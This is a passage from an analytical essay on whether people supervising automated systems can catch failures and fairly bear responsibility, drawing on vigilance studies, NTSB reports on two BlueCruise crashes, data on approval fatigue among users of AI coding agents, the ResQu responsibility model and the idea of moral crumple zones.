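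The evidence is mixed. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that a system's reliability made no difference to how much people's minds wandered while they supervised it. The experiment had only 16 participants, all volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Or people's minds may wander because the task is dull, whether or not they trust the machine.

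*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor and colleagues, casts serious doubt on whether making drivers watch the road would solve the problem. On a test track, drivers supervised a car that handled steering and speed without trouble for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not prevent such crashes.

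Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not realise they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. A rubbish bag is a weak test, since some people would choose to drive over one, but drivers hit the stationary car as well. Supervision therefore requires people to recognise when they must act, as well as to look.

### Following the machine against the evidence

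Automation bias affects people who are paying attention. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, about a hundred people made decisions with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the aid was wrong, their decisions were less accurate and took longer. The delay suggests that some of them had noticed a conflict. The study's two genetic groups lost different amounts of accuracy, so people may not be equally prone to the bias.

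A drop in accuracy when an aid is wrong does not by itself prove bias, because people have also lost the help of a correct aid. It is fairer to compare them with people working unaided. If the unaided people do better, the wrong aid has misled some of the people using it.

Such losses can still be worth accepting. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people make more accurate decisions with highly reliable aids than with less reliable ones, and that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. A doctor who always defers to a very good scan-reading program, for example, will be right most of the time but will catch none of the program's errors.

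Hospitals that rely on a clinician to catch software errors need one who does not readily defer to the software. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that relying on clinicians' vigilance is unsafe, and propose ways for designers to help clinicians stay vigilant.

### How a better machine can be harder to supervise

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, applies these findings to cars. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he imagines a car that stops at only half of stop signs. Its driver will not trust it and will be ready to brake at every sign. If another car has stopped at 999 signs in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver will be ready to brake when it drives through the thousandth.

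The danger on the road depends on both the machine and the supervisor. If the machine fails *f* times per mile and the supervisor misses a share *m* of the failures, the rate of failures that nobody corrects is *f* × *m*. Some invented figures show what can happen as the machine improves:

| The car fails once every | The supervisor misses | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% | one per 10,000 miles |
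| 1,000 miles | 20% | one per 5,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 50% | one per 20,000 miles |

Between the first two rows, the car becomes ten times more reliable, but the share of failures the supervisor misses grows twentyfold, so the danger doubles. A company that had found the car safe with a driver watching, at one failure per 100 miles, would be wrong to assume that the improved version must be safer. In the last row, the car is ten times more reliable again, but the share missed grows only two and a half times, so the danger falls to a quarter of its previous level.

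The table also shows that a poor supervisor can still be useful. The inattentive driver in the middle row corrects four out of five failures in a car that would otherwise have one uncorrected failure per 1,000 miles. The car in the last row would have one per 10,000 miles without any supervisor, the same rate as the worst car with a nearly perfect supervisor. Greater reliability can therefore make up for the loss of attention, but only if the improvement is large enough.

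If a machine becomes ten times more reliable, its supervisor can miss more failures than before only if they were missing less than 10 per cent to begin with, because no one can miss more than 100 per cent. Few of the experiments started from so low a rate. In the visual search study, when targets became five times rarer, the share that people missed rose from 42 to 60 per cent, but the number they missed per 100 displays fell from about 21 to about 6.

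Drivers are more likely than participants searching displays to fit the pattern in the table. They begin by watching closely, because the car is new and the danger is real, and may later stop watching altogether. There is strong evidence that people supervise reliable machines badly, but weaker evidence that improving a machine makes the whole system more dangerous. Whether it does depends on how attentive the supervisors were at the start.

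Koopman adds that drivers learn about a car one feature at a time. If it handles traffic lights well but hesitates at stop signs, they will relax at lights and stay ready at signs. He argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights is more dangerous than one that never stops at any, because the driver of the second car knows they must always do the stopping. This selective attention works well for failures the driver has seen before but badly for new ones.

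### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds straight, the car gives a warning, and if the driver keeps looking away, the warnings escalate until the car brakes.

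Two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using hands-free partial automation hit stationary vehicles at night in early 2024, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026), contains an unusually detailed record of what the drivers supervising the automation were doing when it failed.

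| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Time for which the stopped car could be in view | about 12 s | about 5 s, less if traffic blocked the view |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Braking or steering by the driver | none | none |
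| Emergency braking by the car | none | none |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Those glances at the road totalled one second, and each was too short for him to see that the Honda ahead was not moving. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

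The monitoring system also recorded the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him twice in the previous half-minute for longer spells of looking away, but it could not add up the short ones. A forward glance of just 0.2 seconds reset its five-second timer, so each glance at the road gave him another five seconds to look at the screen.

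In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. The NTSB also estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further.

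The car's own sensors did no better. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because at long range it may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. Ford had set a strict criterion for braking, for much the same reason that a person would. Emergency braking is a separate system, and Ford told investigators it would not expect current versions to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence in conditions like these. In Philadelphia the sensors identified the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. The owner's manual warns of various limitations but does not mention the 65 mph rule, so a driver could not have learned from it that stopped cars needed special attention at that speed.

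The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. In both cities, the driver of a car ahead had just swerved around the same stopped vehicles, although in Philadelphia the driver ahead then lost control and hit the barriers. The San Antonio driver had a twelve-second view, which was ample even allowing for the takeover times measured in simulators. On the distinction drawn earlier, he neglected a role he could have performed. The NTSB attributes his neglect to overreliance on the automation, as the experiments on complacency would predict.

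The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about ordinary supervisors, because the driver was impaired and may well have crashed without any automation. Two crashes also can't show how often supervision fails, since investigators have no reason to examine the cases where a BlueCruise driver noticed a stopped car and braked.

### Approving what an AI agent wants to do

People who use AI agents often supervise them by approving requests. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, by default needs the user's approval before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of these requests, and said the result is approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

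The approval rate is consistent with inattention but does not prove it, because an attentive supervisor would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. If 10 in every 1,000 requests would do harm, users who approve 930 and refuse 70 may have refused all 10 harmful ones or none. To measure supervision, researchers would need to know what share of the harmful requests people approve.

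*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. The greater freedom they gave the agent could be a sign of complacency, with people checking less as it builds up a good record, but the more frequent interruptions count against that.

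Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would resemble the selective checking that Sheridan and Hennessy expected of a good supervisor. A less flattering explanation for part of the rise in interruptions is that users who have turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Interruptions also reflect only the problems that users notice, so a user who has stopped reading the output will not interrupt, however many mistakes the agent makes.

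### What monitoring and training can add

Stricter monitoring would probably have caught the San Antonio driver sooner. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars in Europe, sets tougher requirements for its top marks. The car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away instead of five. It must also detect repeated short glances away from the road that add up to ten seconds within any thirty, and only a forward look of at least two seconds resets the count. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road were all far shorter than that. The requirements also cover holding a phone at the top of the wheel, as the Philadelphia driver apparently did.

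A warning helps only if it changes what the driver does. The San Antonio driver got one eight seconds before the crash, looked up, and went back to the screen. The NTSB wants American regulators to require systems that count accumulated glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Koopman goes further and thinks a car should actively manage the driver's attention, and refuse to drive itself if the driver is not attentive enough. That would deal with people who look away, but no test based on gaze would have caught the drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track while looking at it.

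Training can change people's expectations more directly. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals become rare. In one experiment, participants practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, and then performed steadily for the whole session. This may partly explain why trained pilots supervise better than motorists. But practice helps mainly with failures the trainers anticipated, and car owners may never receive any training.

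Some supervisors do catch rare failures without such help. Most of the drivers on Victor's test track avoided the obstacle, although the car had driven reliably for the previous half hour. Participants in the search study found two-fifths of the rare targets, and those in the flight simulation caught about a third of the failures even when the automation's steady performance had made them complacent. Some people can therefore stay watchful over a reliable machine, but these rates are far too low for anyone to depend on the supervisor as the last safeguard.

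Another approach is to leave the supervisor something to do. The NTSB cites research on cars that share the steering with the driver instead of taking it over. These cars hold the centre of the lane less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the driver's attention matters. A manufacturer that advertises how smoothly its cars steer themselves has little incentive to share the steering with the driver.

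## Whether someone can be responsible without control

The argument's fourth premise is that it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for what they cannot do. Most people would agree if "responsible" means deserving blame. But the word has several meanings, and a supervisor can be responsible in one sense but not the others.

### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A lifeguard, for example, is responsible for the swimmers at a pool even when nobody is in danger. Causal responsibility means having made something happen. Liability means being legally bound to pay or be punished for harm. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise.

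Suppose a bank has a program that recommends whether to grant each loan, and employs an officer to make the final decision. Her contract makes her answerable for every decision, and each letter carries her signature. But she sees only the applicant's name, the amount and the recommendation. She follows the program 98 per cent of the time, and when she overrules it she is guessing. She has full role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility, because nearly all the same people would get loans if the bank removed her.

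That "almost" implies that causal responsibility is a matter of degree. Porter and colleagues use a simpler test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The officer passes this test every time, since no letter goes out without her signature. She is therefore a cause of any wrongful refusal, even though she has hardly any influence on whom the bank refuses.

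Writers disagree about whether legal and moral responsibility require causal responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat it as necessary for both. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, says that it is generally necessary for moral responsibility, but that a person can be vicariously responsible without contributing to the harm. An employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's careless driving. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) allows that a society's norms and expectations sometimes create moral responsibility without causation. The fourth premise may therefore be true of one kind of responsibility and false of another.

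### Responsibility without authority

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives three reasons why a supervisor may have little influence over an outcome they are responsible for. The supervisor may lack the authority to act. They may have the authority but be unable to see what the system is doing. Or they may have the authority and see what the system is doing, but still change little because the result depends mostly on the machine and on chance.

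A supervisor without authority is in what engineers call a responsibility-authority double bind. Suppose the bank lets the loan officer query a recommendation, but only the credit department can change it, and the department takes a week to reply. The bank also requires her to send every letter within a day. When she thinks a refusal is wrong, she must either send it under her name or break the bank's rules by holding it back. Her manager could reprimand her for either.

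The bank could end the double bind by letting her overrule the program, but that would not make her a good supervisor, because she would still know nothing about the applicants. A supervisor needs both authority and information, and an employer can easily grant the authority with a line in a contract while neglecting to provide the information.

Porter and colleagues say the duties of a well-designed role should be clear, suit the circumstances and not conflict with the person's other duties. The duties should also be achievable in practice, given the person's abilities and the support available. The researchers give taking over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously as an example of an unachievable duty. They use these criteria to judge whether a role is appropriate, rather than whether a person has it. On this view, the loan officer does have the role in her contract, and the bank that wrote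 it is at fault.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer, who work at Tel Aviv University, devised the ResQu model to put a number on a person's causal responsibility. It uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible outcomes of an event have probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *X* the person's decision. When the person has the final word, their share of responsibility is

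*H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] ÷ *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains for someone who already knows the recommendation, and *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the two together. The share is 0 if the recommendation settles what the person will do, and 1 if it gives no clue. (Two of the later papers on the model misprint *H*(*Y*) as *H*(*X*) in the second version of the formula.)

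Suppose the bank's program says yes and no equally often, and the loan officer follows it 98 per cent of the time, departing from it at random. Her decisions also divide evenly, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

Her share is therefore about 14 per cent. It is more than 2 per cent because entropy takes into account how surprising an event is, and rare events are surprising.

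Other ways of doing her job show what the formula does and does not measure. Suppose the program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, equally often when it says yes and when it says no:

| What the officer does | Her share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 0 | 2% |
| Overrules it in a random 2% of cases | 0.14 | 3.9% |
| Overrules it exactly when it is wrong | 0.14 | 0% |
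| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 98% |

The formula measures how independent a person's decisions are of the machine's, not how good they are. The officer who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, and the one who corrects every error gets the same score as the one who nearly doubles the number of errors. The formula can also mislead as a measure of influence, because the officer who reverses every recommendation scores 0 although she turns nearly every decision into a wrong one.

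The score is also a poor guide to how well a supervisor handles rare failures. If the program erred once in 10,000 decisions and the officer caught every error, her share would be about 0.15 per cent. An excellent supervisor and a useless one can both score close to zero when the program is very reliable. A low score alone therefore does not show that supervision is a fiction.

The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, but courts and employers usually want to know about a single decision. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), adds two measures for a single past event. The first compares how much the person's own information and the machine's each contributed to the person's view of the situation. The second scores how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. The score is 1 for the action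 with the best expected result and falls towards 0 for worse choices.

The second of these supplies the judgement that the table shows to be missing, but someone has to decide how bad each possible outcome is. Douer and Meyer open with the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and whose chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was unreasonable depends partly on how many false warnings the system produced.

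### What the model predicts for weapons

Douer and Meyer apply the original model to a weapon that finds objects, classifies each as a target or not, and fires only if a person agrees. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, as in signal detection theory. The person's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are good. It is 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the person can already see.

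A person's share of responsibility can rise when they disagree with the machine's designers about how bad different errors are. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will rely on the machine less, even if it identifies targets better. In one set of calculations with a machine three times as sensitive as the person, a large disagreement of this kind raised the person's share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

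These results are for an ideal supervisor, who knows exactly how accurate the machine is and combines its advice with their own observations in the best possible way. The model also assumes that the supervisor and the machine observe different, uncorrelated features of each object. It does not include time and requires both to behave in a statistically stable way, which rules out learning, fatigue and complacency.

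Because the model ignores time, it assigns the same share of responsibility to a person who must approve each shot as to one who can only veto it. Yet if both look away, the first person's weapon does not fire and the second's does.

The person in the model has the final word on every shot. Their share is low because an ideal decision-maker usually defers to a much better machine, not because they lack power. This matters for the fourth premise, which is about what people *cannot* do. A person who could have refused but had good reason not to may deserve no blame, though not because they were unable to refuse.

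### How people behave and what they feel

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the theory with the behaviour of 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each student saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the long ones as defective, with help from a machine that showed a red or green light. Defective and sound rectangles overlapped in length. For half the students, the overlap was so great that even an ideal judge would be right only about 69 per cent of the time. For the others, the figure was about 87 per cent. Every student worked with two machines, one about 69 per cent accurate and the other about 87 per cent. The students gained points for correct decisions and lost points for mistakes. Afterwards, they rated their own contribution on a scale of 1 to 7.

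| Student | Machine | Share in theory | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

All three columns rank the four conditions in the same order, so the theory predicted when people would contribute more and when they would feel that they had. The size of the contribution differed greatly from the prediction only for the less accurate students working with the accurate machine. They took almost four times the share they should have because they overestimated their own ability, and they did worse than the machine would have done alone. A second experiment with 30 students repeated this condition and found a similar share, 43 per cent.

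The second experiment also included an equally sensitive machine that was so cautious it flagged 65 per cent of the good items. The students largely ignored it, and their causal share rose to 85 per cent, but they told good items from bad no better than they could have unaided. Both of these failures would count as successes under a rule that required supervisors to have a large causal share.

How responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. They judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves.

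### Blame in a dairy

In a real workplace, other people may judge an operator very differently. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

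Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that nine times in ten they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. When an operator thinks a container still has milk in it and the sensor indicates that it is empty, the sensor is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Climbing up to look takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty. Flushing a container that still has milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for trusting the sensor. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a ResQu share of zero.

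The researchers described a case to five staff members in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The operator among the five thought the person in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. In another case, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the cost of the delay.

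Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people's answers about imaginary cases are only anecdotal. The critics' view of the first case was also more reasonable than a score of zero suggests. The shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. On the average costs, checking is worthwhile if the chance that the container still has milk in it is above about 13 per cent. The operator could not have established that from memory but could have by calling the shift manager, and the staff blamed the operator for not calling. The zero applies to a policy of relying on the sensor and the operator's own memory, without the option of asking somebody else.

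### "Ought implies can"

Philosophers call the principle behind the fourth premise "ought implies can", and usually associate it with Immanuel Kant. It holds that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. A bystander who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though they may have a duty to call for help.

The principle excuses people from doing what is impossible, but not what is merely difficult. It does not excuse the driver in the San Antonio crash, who had time to brake, but it would excuse an attentive driver whose car ran a red light with too little warning for anyone to stop it. Some cases fall in between, where people could have acted but had no reason to think they should. The dairy operator, for example, was physically able to check the container. The operator's excuse is justified ignorance, which fails if the operator ought to have asked.

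Supporters of the present arrangements have at least four replies to the premise.

A person who turns on a system they cannot supervise may be responsible for turning it on, because people can be to blame for an inability they brought on themselves. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still to blame for driving. How far this responsibility goes depends on what the person knew. Ford's manual left out BlueCruise's 65 mph rule, for example, so drivers could not knowingly have accepted the risk it created.

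The reply also gets weaker as machines improve. If Lois's car is safer with the software on than with Lois driving, she was right to switch it on, and it is hard to see what she did wrong. The reply fails for many employees, such as the loan officer, because their employer chose the software.

Accepting a paid job as a supervisor creates duties that other people do not have, but someone can be paid to cover losses as well as to prevent them. An insurer must pay for the storm damage it covers, though it is not to blame for the storm. Similarly, a salary high enough to cover the risk might justify making a supervisor pay for some losses, but it would not make them guilty of errors they could not have caught. A supervisor who knew the job was impossible and said nothing may deserve blame for giving false reassurance, which is a different fault from missing the error.

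The law sometimes imposes strict liability, which makes people pay without proof that they were at fault. It may also impose what Porter and colleagues call an absolute duty, which a person must meet whatever the effort, time or cost. Such rules are meant to compensate victims without a long argument about fault, and to encourage whoever controls a risk to reduce it. The premise that responsibility requires control fails as a general claim, because liability without control is coherent and can be fair.

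Those purposes are a poor reason to hold the supervisor liable, however. A loan officer who cannot influence the program cannot make it safer, and she is less able than the bank to compensate the bank's customers. Strict liability fits an employer or manufacturer better, and some laws impose it on them. Punishment is also harder to justify than compensation, because a prison sentence, unlike an insurance payment, implies wrongdoing.

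**Responsibility can mean a duty to explain and repair.** *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military AI, reports a declaration's definition of moral responsibility as a matter of who is accountable or answerable for an event. The declaration treats responsibility as a relationship, so it matters to whom a person is responsible as well as for what. A supervisor can answer for an event they could not have prevented. The dairy operator can stop the milk flow, report the broken sensor and tell the manager what happened without anyone first having to prove fault.

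This is the most attractive of the four replies, but "ought implies can" still applies to it. The loan officer cannot explain a refusal to an applicant if the bank does not show her the program's reasons, and she cannot repair it if only the credit department can reopen the case. To give her these duties fairly, the bank would have to give her access to those reasons and the authority to reopen cases. These would be easier to provide than the ability to catch every error in time, because she could use them at her own pace after the refusal.

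### Meaningful human control

The replies so far are attempts to hold people responsible despite their lack of control. Another approach is to question whether the control that matters has to be moment-to-moment. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The term spread through United Nations debates on autonomous weapons, but it has no agreed definition. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that people added the word "meaningful" because the presence of a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

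*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account. It builds on guidance control, a concept developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control if their action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons, even if they had no alternative. In a standard example, a learner turns right in a dual-control car. The learner guides the car even if the instructor would otherwise have forced it to turn right.

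The illustration is about something the learner does, whereas critics of supervision are mainly concerned with omissions, such as failing to brake. People who had no alternative are harder to blame for omissions than for actions. If the brakes had been disconnected, for example, the learner would not be responsible for failing to stop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful control of a machine. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. A car that slows near a school because children may run out meets this condition better than one that only keeps to the speed limit. The second, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or uses it, as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of doctors' attitudes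 to AI. That person has to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a matter of whether the system's behaviour changes in line with the reasons and goals of the people who control it. Tracking does not depend mainly on a person causing each action. A modern lift arguably meets both the tracking and tracing conditions without an attendant, because it goes where its passengers want and its engineers understand how it works. So meaningful human control does not always need a supervisor. Meeting both conditions also does not show that the supervisor is the right person to hold responsible, because tracing requires only one suitable person, who may be an engineer.

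In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) applied the two conditions to 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. For tracking, they compared what drivers said about four safety features with Tesla's descriptions and with how safe the drivers felt. More than 80 per cent of the comments on lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were favourable on both counts. Drivers credited emergency braking and collision warnings with preventing crashes, but also described cars that failed to react to debris or braked for no reason.

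One driver with no peripheral vision on the right valued the blind-spot display when changing lanes. Another reported that strong sunlight could blind the cameras. A driver facing both problems would have trouble noticing the error they had agreed to catch.

To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues asked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to act and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, and some rested a hand there just to satisfy the sensor. Many said they were less attentive or less ready to act with Autopilot than with Full Self-Driving, which they trusted less. Nineteen said they kept control and responsibility. One expected to lose in court if they tried to blame Autopilot.

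The researchers concluded that drivers knew they were accountable. This is good evidence that Tesla's message had reached them, but weaker evidence of meaningful control. The criteria came from Tesla's instructions, and drivers must agree to remain "in control of and responsible for" the car before using Autopilot. A driver who repeats this in an interview has accepted the role but has not shown that they can perform it. Drivers' reports of being alert are not reliable either, since the San Antonio driver also said he had been paying attention. The researchers also recruited largely through Tesla interest groups, whose members may be unusually keen and well informed.

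An experiment gives another reason to be careful with what drivers say about control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a simulator with a car that steered towards a motorcyclist without warning once in each automated drive. People who reacted more slowly tended to rate their control higher, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The sample was small and young, and the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that how much control drivers feel is a poor measure of how much they have.

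George and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. In one, they steered together throughout. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted sooner and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist when they shared the steering. Designers can therefore change how much control a supervisor has, so the law does not always have to treat a lack of control as fixed.

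### Where the assignment breaks down

Whether someone can coherently be made responsible for a machine they cannot control depends on what "responsible" means. An employer cannot assign causal responsibility. A contract that says the loan officer "controls" lending decisions is false if she does not, and signing it does not change her influence over them.

Role responsibility can be assigned to someone whether or not they can fulfil it. As an instruction, however, it is incoherent if it demands the impossible, because nobody can follow it. Morally blaming someone for not doing the impossible is also incoherent, unless they are to blame for something earlier, such as drinking before driving. If supervising the machine is difficult but possible, the duty makes sense, though it may be unfair to impose it without enough time, training or information, and unfair to blame the person as heavily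 as if the task had been easy.

It makes sense to hold someone liable even for what they could not control. Making a supervisor liable may still be unfair if they never agreed to bear the loss or were not paid enough to do so, and it may be ineffective if they cannot make the machine safer. A supervisor without control can also have a duty to explain what happened and repair the harm, as long as they have the records and authority to do so.

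A driver has time to correct some of a car's errors but not others, so a single job can include both possible and impossible duties. Tesla states that drivers are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, without distinguishing between errors they have time to correct and errors they do not.

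## How blame moves to the supervisor

The fifth premise begins with the claim that naming a supervisor moves blame. Testing this requires some idea of who would be blamed if there were no supervisor. For cars, surveys give a rough answer. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) summarises research in which people blamed the driver for a crash in an ordinary car and the manufacturer for a crash in a fully autonomous one. When a partly automated car crashed, they mostly blamed the driver, even if the software had been driving for a long time. Giving a person the duty to watch therefore seems to keep blame away from the manufacturer.

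### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Unlike a scapegoat, whom others choose to blame, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing it, because of how designers and regulators have divided the work. If everyone assumes the technology is sound, they can attribute a failure only to the operator.

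Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

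Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant, but said that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers who gave them misleading instruments and the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks and cut corners on valve tests.

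Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, when he should have pushed it down. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if the correct action had caused the stall. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

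French investigators listed several causes, including poor feedback from the aircraft and poor training. American news reports focused on the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type because they iced up.

Elish traces part of this pattern to certification, which doesn't cover how the pilot and autopilot work together. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot can therefore meet the standard while handing over an aircraft in trouble, and if the pilot then loses control, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

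Three Mile Island is a better example of blame without control than the plane crash. The operators there lacked the information they needed, whereas Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover. The pilots did make the error, although blaming them does not fully explain the crash.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. The screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated it. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that they reported the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and that the technicians could not have seen it. On her account, operators should attract the most blame when an accident is public at once and they visibly did something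 wrong. She chose her four accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often that happens.

### From a duty to an accusation

Blame usually reaches the supervisor in stages, beginning long before an accident. Carmakers' terms of use give drivers the duty to watch the system, as Beckers and colleagues note. In aviation, a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. Elish observes that its wording has stayed the same for decades while automation has taken over most of the flying.

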